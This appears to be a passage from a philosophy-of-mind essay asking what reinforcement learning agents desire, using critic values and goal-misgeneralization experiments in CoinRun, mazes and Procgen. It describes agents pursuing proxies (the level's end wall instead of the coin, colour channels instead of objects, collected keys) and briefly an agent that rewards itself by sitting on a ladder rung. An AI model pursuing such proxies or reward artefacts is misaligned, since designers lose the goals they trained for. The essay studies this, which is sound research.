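If the critic gives both levels the same value, a single update can reinforce wasting a step in Level 1 and discourage the best action in Level 2. These effects cancel on average because V is only a baseline here. But each update changes the policy that produces the next sample, so learning can take a much worse path to the same result.

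Across the 16 Procgen games, separate outputs raised the average normalized score on unseen levels by 40.8%. The score went from 3.39 to 4.39 in Ninja and from 5.76 to 6.80 in CoinRun. On BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, critics with entirely separate networks for each terrain learned much more slowly than critics with a shared encoder and separate outputs. So information about the level can help an agent on new levels, as long as only the critic receives it. A critic that isn't told which level the agent is in can get some of the same benefit by treating the background as a label.

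### Four readings of the background feature

Suppose a researcher finds a unit in the Ninja critic that responds to Level 1's black background and raises V by 0.25. The agent might want black backgrounds. On Neander's theory, the unit represents black, since black is what it discriminates. But this reading also needs a theory of desire on which the agent wants black, and the received-reward version doesn't provide one, because the game never rewards black. On the predicted-reward version, a response to a cue is a desire for what the cue predicts. Pober allows that an animal can come to want a cue for its own sake, but treats cues in general as indicators of desires. Dretske's rule requires a movement that results in black, and nothing the agent does changes the background. The unit also stays active throughout the level, so it barely affects the TD errors.

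The reading would be easier to test if the agent could control the background. Suppose Level 2 had a switch that turned the background black. If V rose to 9.76, pressing the switch would produce a TD error of about 0.24, and with λ below 1 the actor might learn to press it. But pressing it would bring the agent no closer to the goal, so the critic would learn from later errors that black added no value there. If the agent kept seeking black after its predictions became accurate, that would be evidence that it wanted black.

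On a second reading, the agent wants to reach the goal and takes black as a sign that the goal is near. This reading has the form Pober's definition requires, with black as the cue and reaching the goal as the object. As with the coin, either the training history or the critic's own features would have to link the cue to the object. To find such a link in the features, the researcher would have to show that a black background activates a representation of the goal while the goal is still off the screen.

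Shea's theory supports the second reading's account of the unit. Black backgrounds have no general connection with short levels, but the two went together throughout training because the agent kept replaying the same levels. That correlation explains why the unit improved the critic's predictions, so the unit plausibly represents something about the rest of the level. This also naturally explains the critic's error on a long new level with a black background, which is that it represents the level as short.

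"Near" may be too specific, though. V falls from 9.76 to 9.51 if the goal is 26 steps farther away, or if the distance stays the same but the chance of reaching the goal drops from 100% to about 97.4%. Nothing in the critic's training requires it to distinguish these cases. If nothing else in the network distinguishes them either, the content is indeterminate between "near" and "safe", and "good prospects" would be a fairer description than either.

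A third possibility is that the agent has one desire per level. The critics with separate outputs suggest this, since each output is trained only on its own level. The theory of desire would have to count desires by the parts of the critic that predict reward, and the theory of content would have to treat "the goal of Level 1" and "the goal of Level 2" as different objects. An awkward consequence of counting this way is that an agent would have thousands of desires if its critic memorized every state separately, as a lookup table does.

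Different expectations don't require different desires. Someone who expects faster service at one café than at another can want the same coffee at both. At most, Pober's version implies that the agent wants to reach the goal slightly more in Level 1, because it predicts slightly more reward there. If reaching Level 1's goal matters to the agent only as an instance of reaching a goal, the level-specific desire is a realizer desire, which the reward theory isn't meant to explain.

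Finally, the unit might be noise without content. This reading requires a theory on which a correlation that holds only in the training levels is too accidental to give a state content. It gets some support from the fact that the program can be described without mentioning content, as adding 0.25 when the frame is black. But training favored this response because it made predictions more accurate, so "noise" describes it poorly. The word fits better when a new level has a background unlike any in training, because V's response to that background has no record of improving predictions.

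If the agent has any desire, the second reading seems best, with "near" replaced by "good prospects". On that reading, the unit contributes to the agent's expectations but doesn't add a new object of desire. Someone who thinks desire requires an internal link between cue and object, and finds none in the critic, should conclude that this unit gives no evidence of a desire.

### Sweeteners and other proxies

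The strangeness of wanting black backgrounds is a weak objection to the idea that an agent wants them. Animals pursue things that merely accompanied what was good for them in the past. Scientific American describes an experiment with sucralose, a sweetener without calories. Normal mice consumed more of it than water, and it raised the dopamine in their brains. In genetically altered mice that didn't show this preference, only real sugar raised dopamine. It doesn't seem absurd to say that the normal mice wanted something sweet, even though the sucralose didn't feed them.

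A proxy can also lose its effect. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) separated taste from nutrition in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*. Taste alone made animals prefer a food and eat more of it, but unlike sugar, it didn't lead them to work harder for the food over time. After earlier exposure to saccharin, a calorie-free sweetener, the dopamine response to it was much weaker, while the response to sugar persisted.

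Something similar should happen with the switch in Level 2. Black would be reinforcing at first because of what it had predicted, and its effect would fade as the prediction kept failing. The critic is like an animal that has only tasted sweetness along with calories, because the prediction never fails on the original training levels.

The comparison gives more support to reading black as a sign than to reading it as something the agent wants. A mouse can seek out sweetness, and getting it affects the mouse's reward system even when no calories follow. The Ninja agent can't seek out black, and the game gives no reward for it. So the main problem with attributing a desire for black to the agent is that black has never reinforced anything it did; if it had, the desire would be no stranger than a taste for saccharin.

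### Whether the encoders should matter

Raileanu and Fergus addressed overfitting by separating the actor's network from the critic's. Earlier agents with separate networks had trained badly, because an actor's own learning signal is sparse and noisy, and separation removed the critic's signal, which had helped the actor form useful features. Raileanu and Fergus therefore also trained the actor's network to predict advantages. On new Ninja levels, their agent averaged 6.8, compared with 5.9 for PPO.

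Its critic still produced values that rose in nearly a straight line. Separation had kept the shortcut from affecting the actor but hadn't removed it from the critic. In Garcin and colleagues' measurements, a shared encoder kept 65% of the level information available in the frames, while a separate critic kept 88%, so separation may even strengthen the shortcut. If what the critic's features discriminate determined what the agent desires, an agent that did better on new levels could have stranger desires than one that did worse.

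Sharing an encoder with the actor doesn't guarantee that the critic's training will shape it. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares two networks of the same design trained to navigate a maze. One learned values directly, and its features grouped places in equivalent positions in the maze. The other was a PPO agent with a shared encoder, and its features grouped places that called for the same action. Only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were also equivalent in position, so the two groupings were quite different. The PPO critic's values were also less accurate, and Halvagal and colleagues conclude that the actor's learning signal dominated the encoder. Their maze had a single layout, so there were no levels to tell apart. In Procgen the critic evidently has more influence, because the shared encoder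 keeps more level information than a separate actor does.

Whether two agents with different encoders want different things depends on the theory of content. Dretske's and Whyte's rules give them the same desire, while Neander's theory can assign different contents to their critics even if they play identically. On Shea's theory, the features may represent different things, but the outcome that training established is still reaching the goal. Pober's requirement of a link between cue and object doesn't favor either design, because a separate critic could contain both the cue and a representation of the goal.

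Shea's answer seems the most sensible. The choice of encoder can change what an agent uses to predict reward without changing what it is trying to reach. It would be odd if an engineer could give an agent a new desire by rearranging its critic while its rewards and behavior stayed the same. This reasoning doesn't extend to changes that affect the actor. When Liu and colleagues gave the terrain's identity to the actor as well as the critic on BipedalWalker, the agent's performance collapsed on both old and new terrains.

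## When two features coincide in training and separate later

Training on more levels makes backgrounds less useful to a critic, but it doesn't separate two features that coincide on every level, as the coin and the end wall do in CoinRun.

Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments on what happens when such features separate. They found agents that kept their skills in a new situation but used them to pursue something other than what their designers had rewarded, a failure they call goal misgeneralization.

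### Moving the coin

A PPO agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, then played test levels with the coin in a random reachable place. It still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

An agent that runs through a level will touch some coins by accident, so researchers need a baseline for the number it collects. Langosco and colleagues compared visible coins with invisible ones, and their agent missed the visible coins somewhat less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten training runs. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

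In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that cycled through three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. They suggest the trained agent did better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. So the coin seems to have had little or no influence on where these agents went.

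A little variety in training is enough to change this. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and these agents later collected coins anywhere in a level.

### What the critic valued

Langosco and colleagues then recorded the critic's output, V, for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. V was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

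Because they separated the stages, this result rules out more than a single overall average would. If the critic needed both a coin and a wall, the coin should have raised V at the end of the level. If either object was enough, the coin should have raised V earlier, where there is no end wall. It did neither, which leaves a critic that responds to the wall or to some other sign of the end. (The coin could still have raised V in some images and lowered it in others.)

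They also made saliency maps for V, which highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The signs of the attributions were hard to interpret, since buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise V, so they used only the sizes. They concluded from the maps that the wall appears to matter more than the coin, but that the coin might matter somewhat too.

For their last test, they made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it kept moving right and passed through. In the typical episode they plot, V peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall and was lower once the agent had gone through. They concluded that the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

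The evidence about the actor is better than the evidence about the critic, because nobody tested the critic on a frame with only the wall removed. The view from beyond the wall was unlike anything in training, so V may have fallen because the scene was unfamiliar. The place just left of the wall is also where the coin normally stands, so the critic may have assigned high value to that location rather than to the wall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as going to the coin's original location. That description fits the critic's peak well but doesn't fit the actor, which ran past that location when it could.

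The critic's training, rather than a general limit on critics, probably explains why its value doesn't depend on the coin. The Crafter critic that Naderi and colleagues studied gave a diamond its highest value when the agent also had a pickaxe. In Crafter, an agent can find a diamond before it has a pickaxe, so a critic that gave both situations the same value would make errors. In CoinRun training, by contrast, the coin always appeared with a wall.

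### Yellow gems and green numbers

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red line. The agent seemed to care more about color than shape, choosing the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem).

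In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to investigate this. They found that shrinking the original images for the agent made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time, which may have biased agents toward the gem. After they fixed this, most agents still preferred the gem to the red line.

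They found a better explanation in how the agent receives color. Each image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line from the green numbers alone. A yellow gem is also high in green, but a red line isn't, so the agent goes to the gem.

When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. Given a choice between a red line and a green line on a black background, 100 agents split roughly evenly. Their preference between the two lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to the red line. The agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on.

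For many of these agents, "high in green" is a more accurate description of what they respond to than "yellow." But one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it cared about shape first and color second.

### How agents come to learn the proxy

A proxy goal calls for much the same behavior as the real goal in training but different behavior elsewhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy when levels that distinguish the two goals are rare. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels distinguish the goals. An agent that pursues only the proxy loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If training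 can stop at any agent whose average score is within ε of the best, it can stop at this one when α is no larger than ε.

The proof shows only that this can happen, so the paper also reports experiments. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the cheese had to be elsewhere in about 10% of levels before the mouse learned to go for the cheese rather than the corner. In another, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough. Methods that replayed the levels on which the agent fell furthest short of the best score needed fewer levels that separated the two features. The share needed therefore depends on the task and the training method, and the 2% that worked in CoinRun isn't a general threshold.

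The order of training can matter too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects with a particular shape and color, then trained some of them on a second goal. Shape usually influenced the agents' later choices more than color did, unlike in the gem experiment. Brown and Young model an object's value as the sum of its features' values. In their model, training on a goal raises the goal object's value to a fixed target, and the features that the network learns more readily get more of the increase.

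Suppose the target is 5 and the network learns "cross" four times as readily as "red" or "ring". In a simplified version of their model, the features end up with these values:

| Training | Cross | Red | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

After the third kind of training, the agent would prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, even though its latest rewards were for rings. After the fourth, it would prefer the ring. In the real agents too, old values persisted, a feature shared by both goals gained value, and a new feature gained less than it would have otherwise. These effects of order seem fairly small, though, since a version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

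### What the training history settles

"Touch the coin", "reach the wall" and "get to the end" all fit the rewards the agent received in training, which is a problem for a theory of content. Armstrong and colleagues showed this with an algorithm that looks for different reward functions consistent with the same data. It compared the training frames and their rewards with frames from 50 new levels, for which it had no rewards, and produced two functions, one for getting the coin and the other for reaching the right-hand side.

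A person could choose between these functions by picking one of two images. An agent that trained further on the coin function got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, while one that maximized the average of the two functions got it in 65.42%. The person's choice added information missing from the training rewards, but that information was about what the designers wanted, so it doesn't establish what the original agent wanted.

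Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behavior. Some of the ambiguity there is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best behavior unchanged. The ambiguity between coin and wall matters because rewarding one or the other changes which behavior is best in levels the agent hasn't seen.

If a theory of content uses only the correlations in the training record, the content is indeterminate between the coin, the wall and the end. But the history also includes what caused the rewards, which was contact with the coin. The content is therefore the coin under Dretske's and Whyte's rules, and touching the coin is what the agent learned to achieve under Shea's theory.

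The maze experiment is harder for these theories. The software gave a reward for reaching one particular object, which it happened to draw as a yellow line. Reaching that object would have earned the same reward of 10 if the designers had drawn it as a blue ring. Neither the color nor the shape helped to cause the reward, so even the full causal history doesn't favor "yellow thing" over "line" as the content of the desire, or the reverse. It favors the goal object itself, which is missing from the test mazes. Whether the gem would satisfy a desire with that history looks indeterminate.

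When the history does give an answer, it can be hard to accept. On a causal-history theory, the agent that jumps against the wall with the coin behind it wants the coin. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the best reason to take this seriously, which is that a history of learning can supply a standard of success. A glacier interacts with its surroundings but has no such standard, so it can't fail. Reinforcement learning selects an agent's outputs for their contribution to reward over a whole episode. Butlin argues that this kind of history gives a system goals, and by that standard the agent at the wall has failed.

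A person who wants to meet a friend can also walk past them without recognizing them, but would turn around if someone pointed the friend out. The coin is already on the agent's screen, and nothing we know about the agent suggests that more information would make it turn back. We can call its behavior a failure by the standard of its training, but that doesn't explain the behavior.

The cheese experiments make the conflict sharper. When the cheese is out of the corner in 1% of training levels, the reward record favors cheese over the corner, yet the mouse can still end up going to the corner. Another agent from Langosco and colleagues was rewarded only for opening chests, and keys were scarce in its training levels. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them, although it needed only half. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed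 in its own inventory. It was plainly pursuing keys at that point, even though its reward history would suggest that it wanted chests.

### Which new situations count

Theories that use the agent's present dispositions can distinguish between desires that fit the training record equally well. For an interpretationist, the agent's behavior when the coin is moved is evidence against "it wants the coin", and its behavior when the wall is permeable is evidence against "it wants to reach the wall". No test has yet separated moving right from getting to the far end, but a level that doubled back to the left would separate them.

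However, the answer can depend on which test a researcher runs. Most of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained seemed to prefer color to shape when the alternative was a red line, but many of the same agents seemed to prefer shape when it was a green line. A dispositional theory has to say which situations count, and it can't count all of them. When the alternative was a blue line, for example, some agents lost much of their ability to reach either object, so the one they touched first is little evidence of what they wanted.

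Shah and colleagues avoid the question by defining goals relative to a setting. They count an agent's behavior as consistent with a goal in a setting if the agent does the corresponding task well there. An agent can therefore have several goals in one setting and different goals in another, and they explicitly don't require it to represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it. This definition works for describing behavior, but if it were used to define desire, an agent's desires could change whenever someone redesigned the screen, even if nothing in the agent had changed.

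We could reasonably count only situations in which the agent is still pursuing something. Langosco and colleagues propose testing for this by comparing how probable a path is if the agent is heading for some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following fixed responses to what is in front of it. On a small grid, the test gave paths to a goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and gave paths that mostly wandered at random 0.07. Restricting the count in this way would exclude many of the breakdowns with the blue line, but it wouldn't help us choose between the red-line and green-line tests, since most agents handled both competently.

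Looking for a pattern across many tests also helps. Brown and Young gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects and fitted one score per object. In their model, an agent chooses an object over one that scores 1 point lower 73% of the time. If A is 1 point above B and B is 1 point above C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the data correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, which object an agent would choose more often. Training had given the agents no reason to be this consistent about objects they had never had to choose between.

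Scores like these are better evidence of what an agent wants than its choice between one gem and one line. But they still come from two-object mazes, and the pattern might differ in other kinds of environment. For now, a claim about an agent's desire should be about as general as the tests behind it.

The researchers didn't update the weights during testing, so the agent's response to a moved coin was already settled when training ended. The test revealed an existing disposition, much as dropping a glass can reveal that it was fragile. If dispositions fix content, the content was also there before the test, though we didn't know it.

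On a causal-history theory, an agent's training history fixes the content of its desire. Its later behavior can't change that content, and can reveal it only by providing evidence about the history. Two agents with the same kind of training therefore have the same desire, even if a different random seed makes one choose the line and the other the gem. I doubt this is the most useful way to describe them.

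The dispositional answer seems better, but it has limits. If the CoinRun agent simply got stuck in levels that double back, its dispositions wouldn't favor "moving right" over "getting to the far end", and the content of its desire would be indeterminate between them. An agent that keeps learning during a test can also acquire a disposition it didn't have before. Armstrong and colleagues trained their agent further and it learned to turn back for coins, but this doesn't show that the original agent had wanted them.

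### When the actor and critic disagree

The permeable wall adds another difficulty because the agent seems to have two different goals. Langosco and colleagues reason that if the actor had generalized consistently with the critic, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it ran past the wall to places the critic rated lower.

This experiment fairly tests whether the two parts generalize in the same way, but not whether the critic's valuation can guide the agent, because V affects behavior only through updates, which had stopped. Suppose V is 9 at the wall and 5 beyond it. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, going through the wall would produce an error of 0.999 × 5 − 9, or about −4, while staying put would produce an error of about −0.01. If learning had continued, these errors would at first have discouraged the agent from going through, but the effect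 would have faded as the critic learned that the wall no longer led to reward.

The agent could be interpreted as having two desires, one to reach the wall and one to move right, but this requires one theory of desire for the critic and another for the actor. The reward theory doesn't count the actor's tendency to move right as a desire, because that tendency doesn't drive any learning. It might count as one on the view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that desires are states whose function is to produce action. Having both desires would be coherent, since people often have conflicting desires, but the agent has no way of weighing them against each other, as people usually can.

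Another interpretation is that the agent has one desire, for the coin, but its critic mistakes the wall for a sign of the coin and its actor has learned a direction that used to lead to the coin. This explains how the disagreement arose. Moving right earned high values from the critic on every training level, so the actor had no more reason to learn to stop at the wall than the critic had to learn to track the coin itself. But on this interpretation, the coin counts as the object of the desire only because of the training history. Pober's version of the theory also requires the reward system to associate the wall with the coin, and the tests give no sign that it does.

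The third possibility is that the agent has no desire of the relevant kind. It has an estimate of future reward that was accurate in training and action tendencies that worked there, but neither has to be about a state of affairs that would satisfy the agent. The actor's behavior looks goal-directed, which counts in favor of a desire on an interpretationist view but isn't enough to establish one on the reward theory.

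Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that did treat a valuable place as rewarding. It played Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function that rewarded it for being in places that usually led to real rewards. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. It makes sense to say this agent wanted to be on the top rung, since being there rewarded it and it stayed. The CoinRun agent never got a reward for being at the wall, and it didn't stay there when it could go further.

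So the critic's high rating of the wall isn't good evidence that the agent wants to reach the wall. For a reward theorist who requires an internal link between cue and object, the rating isn't good evidence that the agent wants the coin either, unless the critic turns out to contain such a link.

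## Weighing other sources for the content: reward function, actor and whole agent

Reading an agent's desires off a critic like CoinRun's faces two difficulties, however well the critic generalizes. Engineers usually leave the critic out when they deploy a trained agent, and the critic's features keep changing while the agent is still learning.

### An agent without its critic

The CoinRun actor doesn't use V to choose actions, so after training the critic only uses computing time. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that their field treats learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop learning. An agent that kept adapting, as they would prefer, would need to keep its critic.

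On the reward theory, a desire is a lasting feature of how an agent is organized, so it would survive freezing the weights, much as a person's desires survive anesthesia. Deleting the critic destroys that organization, so an agent that had wanted the coin would then want nothing, even though it played exactly as before.

A reward theorist can accept this and say that desires belong only to the learning agent. The deployed actor would have habits formed by those desires. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a test psychologists use to make a similar distinction. They move the water in a maze to a new place. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little training, they count this as evidence of a goal rather than a habit. A frozen actor can't learn at all, so if coins became worthless, it would run through the levels just as it did before.

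The problem with this reply is clearer with people. Suppose a mother loses the ability to learn from reward overnight but still makes her children's breakfast and worries when they are late. It would be odd to say that she no longer wants them to be well. But she also plans and has feelings, and other theories can use these to explain why she still has desires. The CoinRun actor has only its trained responses, so the example counts more against the reward theory of human desire than against what the theory implies about CoinRun.

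Another reply relies on Butlin's argument that a history of learning can supply a standard of success. If so, the deployed agent would still have a goal after its critic was deleted, because the deletion wouldn't change that history. But a reward theorist requires more than a goal for a desire, and the content would come from the training history instead of the critic.

Some agents also keep using a critic after training. In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its value network evaluates possible future positions, which affects how likely the program is to choose the moves leading to them. This happens without any reward signal or learning. Butlin is asking whether AI systems could have experiences that feel good or bad, and sees no reason to think that such experiences would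 require continued training.

AlphaGo is a hard case for the reward theory because its value network helps cause its moves but doesn't drive any learning during play. Pober's argument that predicted reward comes early enough to cause action fits AlphaGo much better than CoinRun, but Pober's definition still includes a learning signal.

An agent can also keep learning after its weights are frozen. Butlin describes algorithm distillation, in which a network receives its past observations, actions and rewards as input. The network can link a reward to what came before it and act differently afterwards.

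For CoinRun, it seems most consistent for a reward theorist to say that only the learning agent has desires. Findings from the critic would then be evidence of what the agent wanted during training, and the deployed agent would have no desires.

### A critic that keeps changing

At the edge of the pit, a single update raised the weight on "coin in view" from 4 to 4.093. The critic then responded slightly more strongly to the same thing, so the agent's existing desire became at most slightly stronger, and the agent did not gain a new one. The desire's content would change only if the feature came to represent something else, for example if a unit that once responded to coins began responding to walls. Even then, Shea's theory might still count the unit as representing a coin.

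In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes treats constant change in desires as normal. Byrnes pictures a learning agent as a creature with desires plus a "little demon" that edits them whenever they don't match the rewards. Someone who now prefers chocolate ice cream may prefer strawberry in a few years, and needn't mind the change.

Byrnes also explains why desires might settle. Once something predicts a reward accurately, the prediction errors disappear and the editing stops. A child learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards, and much later learns that certain signals in the brain predict them too. Because candy already predicts the rewards, the later discovery doesn't by itself make the child want the brain signals. In CoinRun, this would protect whichever feature first predicted reward well, which might be the wall.

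The critic also keeps changing because V depends on how well the agent plays. Suppose an agent at the edge of a pit reaches the coin half the time, and after more practice 90% of the time. If the coin gives a reward of 10 and we ignore discounting, V rises from 5 to 9. On the predicted-reward version, the agent's desire for the coin has nearly doubled, although only its skill at jumping has changed. People can want something just as much when they have little chance of getting it, so changes in V are a poor guide to changes in desire.

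### What the reward function can supply

The game's reward function has neither problem, since it doesn't change during training or when the critic is deleted. It also gives a simple content, touching the coin. But an agent whose only relevant features concerned walls could learn from the same rewards without representing coins.

Abel and Ho raise a different problem, that a reward function isn't yet a content. They compare rewards to the syntax of a language, because a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Rewards combine into values, which have meaning because they rank policies, or ways of behaving, by preference. Two reward functions that produce the same ranking mean the same thing, much as an active and a passive sentence can report the same event.

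Potential-based shaping is their example of rewording a goal without changing its meaning. The critic's values enter the TD errors as such a potential, so replacing one critic with another would also only reword the agent's goal.

This favors the reward function over the critic, but a ranking of policies doesn't by itself give the content of the agent's desires. On the ordinary CoinRun levels, a reward for reaching the wall would rank the policies almost the same way as a reward for touching the coin.

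Standard reward functions can't express every goal anyway, according to a 2021 theorem that Abel and Ho discuss. Suppose someone wants to walk on the same side of the road on Monday and Tuesday and doesn't care which side it is. Let the rewards for left and right be a and b on Monday, and c and d on Tuesday. Then a + c and b + d must both be greater than a + d and b + c. This is impossible, because

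(a + c) + (b + d) = (a + d) + (b + c).

A reward that depended on a record of Monday's choice would solve the problem, but a standard reward depends only on the present situation and action. The desire is ordinary, so some things a person could want don't correspond to any standard reward function.

### Fitting a goal to behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behavior, but too many reward functions fit the same behavior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention the extreme case of a constant reward. All actions are then equally good, so any behavior is optimal.

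They prove a more informative result about agents that get a bonus for varying their actions. Pick any value function V for such an agent. If each action has a certain outcome and the bonus has a weight of 1, exactly one reward function gives the agent both that V and the behavior we observe:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s'),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s.

Suppose an agent at the edge of a pit can jump or wait. If it waits, it stays there. If it jumps, it lands beside the coin, where its only possible action is to touch the coin and end the level. We observe that it jumps 60% of the time. With γ = 0.9 and V at the edge set to 9.16, the formula allows all of these explanations:

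| Assumed V beside the coin | Reward for jumping | Reward for waiting | Reward for touching the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.61 | 0 | 0 | 9.61 |
| 0 | 8.65 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | 17.65 | 0 | −10 |

The first agent wants the coin. The second likes jumping and is indifferent to the coin, and the third likes jumping so much that it puts up with a coin it dislikes. All three jump 60% of the time.

Doubling every reward doesn't change which behavior is best, and according to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), neither does adding the same amount to every reward. Adding a constant would matter in CoinRun, though, because levels end, and an agent that got 1 point for every step would have a reason not to finish. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an engineer often doesn't need to find a unique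 reward function, since all the plausible ones may lead to the same result. Someone asking what the agent wants still needs to distinguish between the three rows of the table.

Watching the agent in other environments helps. Say we move the coin one step further from the landing place and give each agent time to adapt. Because of the extra distance, the first agent now jumps only 57% of the time, while the second still jumps 60% and the third 63%. Cao and colleagues prove that behavior in sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to an added constant. However, the result assumes that the agent does the best it can in each environment. A frozen CoinRun actor just responds to whatever features the new level activates, so its behavior there may not be optimal for any simple goal.

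The same theorem gives the best argument for consulting the critic. Behavior alone does not determine V, but behavior and V together determine the reward. In the table, a critic that assigned 9.61 to the place beside the coin would indicate the first row.

But the method works only if the critic is accurate and the actor is pursuing the same rewards that the critic predicts. It fails for the agent that ran through the permeable wall. If V is 9 at the wall and 5 beyond it, and γ is 0.999, the formula gives a reward of about 4 for passing through, ignoring the small term for the action's probability. It looks as if the agent strongly wants to go through walls, but nobody rewarded it for that. The 4 comes entirely from the disagreement between the actor and the critic.

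### Separate models of the world and of reward

Other agents predict what will happen separately from evaluating it. Byrnes describes a design with three learned parts: a world model that predicts events, a reward model that predicts the reward at each step, and a value function that predicts the rewards after that step. The agent imagines where its actions would lead and chooses a plan that the reward model and value function rate highly.

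Byrnes gives a reason for an agent to have both a reward model and a value function. If V suddenly falls during an imagined sequence, the agent can't tell from V alone whether its estimates are inconsistent or it should expect a reward at that step. In CoinRun, V falls from almost 10 to 0 when the agent touches the coin, because no reward remains. Judged by V alone, getting the coin looks very bad, but a reward model would predict a reward of 10 at that step.

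Such an agent could have the link between cue and object that a bare critic lacks. When the agent saw the coin across a pit, its world model would predict touching the coin, and its reward model would respond to that prediction. The sight of the coin would be the cue, touching it would be the object, and the agent would represent both. A researcher could then give the reward model two imagined outcomes, touching the coin with no wall nearby and reaching the wall with no coin, and see which one it rated highly.

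This agent could also pass the test that the frozen actor fails. If the reward model's response to touching the coin dropped to −10, the agent would avoid the coin in its next plan, without relearning the value of every place along the way. Byrnes similarly explains the behavior of the rats that suddenly needed salt. In his account, one learned function predicts whether a plan will lead to eating salt, and a second mechanism weighs that prediction by how much salt the body currently needs.

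A learned reward model could even satisfy the received-reward version of the theory, because some agents train on imagined experience, using the reward model's output in place of r. In those agents, the agent's own representation of touching the coin contributes to the reward term, which is the one part of the learning signal that later steps don't subtract.

Butlin draws a related distinction in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024). Reinforcement learning systems in general can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, but those that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something that could reasonably count as acting for reasons.

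The content would be easier to find, but it still might not be the coin. A reward model trained only on ordinary CoinRun levels could assign its reward of 10 to reaching the wall, just as the critic could assign high value to it.

The world model may also fail to represent the outcome at all. Abel and Ho discuss models that keep only what matters for value, like a driver's mental map that leaves out bike paths. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) goes further and proposes that state representations themselves sort what is relevant to an agent's goals from what isn't. If a world model kept only differences in value, it would treat a coin worth 10 and a gem worth 10 as the same outcome, and the agent's desire would be indeterminate between them. So the model has to learn to predict more than value before we can infer anything definite from it about what the agent wants.

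### Human values in a learned critic

Byrnes thinks that people have this kind of architecture and that their desires are part of it. *Reward Function Design*, also by Byrnes, explains why the learned parts matter more than the true reward. When an agent of this kind makes a complex plan, it generally evaluates the plan with its learned value function, because it can't consult the reward function. The two functions can differ in unfamiliar situations.

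In Byrnes's account, the critic evaluates thoughts and plans before the person acts, so it influences action in a way that CoinRun's critic does not. Byrnes treats the link between the critic's evaluations and desire as almost true by definition. On this view, someone who says "I didn't want to exercise, but I did it anyway" must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it attractive on balance.

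The idea could extend to abstract values. A person who values freedom would have a critic that responds to the concept of freedom. This raises the worry that people could reward themselves by daydreaming about freedom, but a critic that learns from results should come to distinguish daydreams from plans, because plans are more often followed by something good.

Heroin is a more difficult example. It would strongly activate the reward system of most people who took it, yet most people who have never taken it don't want it. If desires depended on how the critic would respond to the drug itself, all these people would want heroin without knowing it. A defender can say that the relevant response is to the plan of taking heroin, including the addiction and misery that might follow, and that this response is negative. That seems right, but then the response depends largely on what the person knows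 about the consequences. Someone who examined only the critic, without the thoughts it was evaluating, would miss that knowledge.

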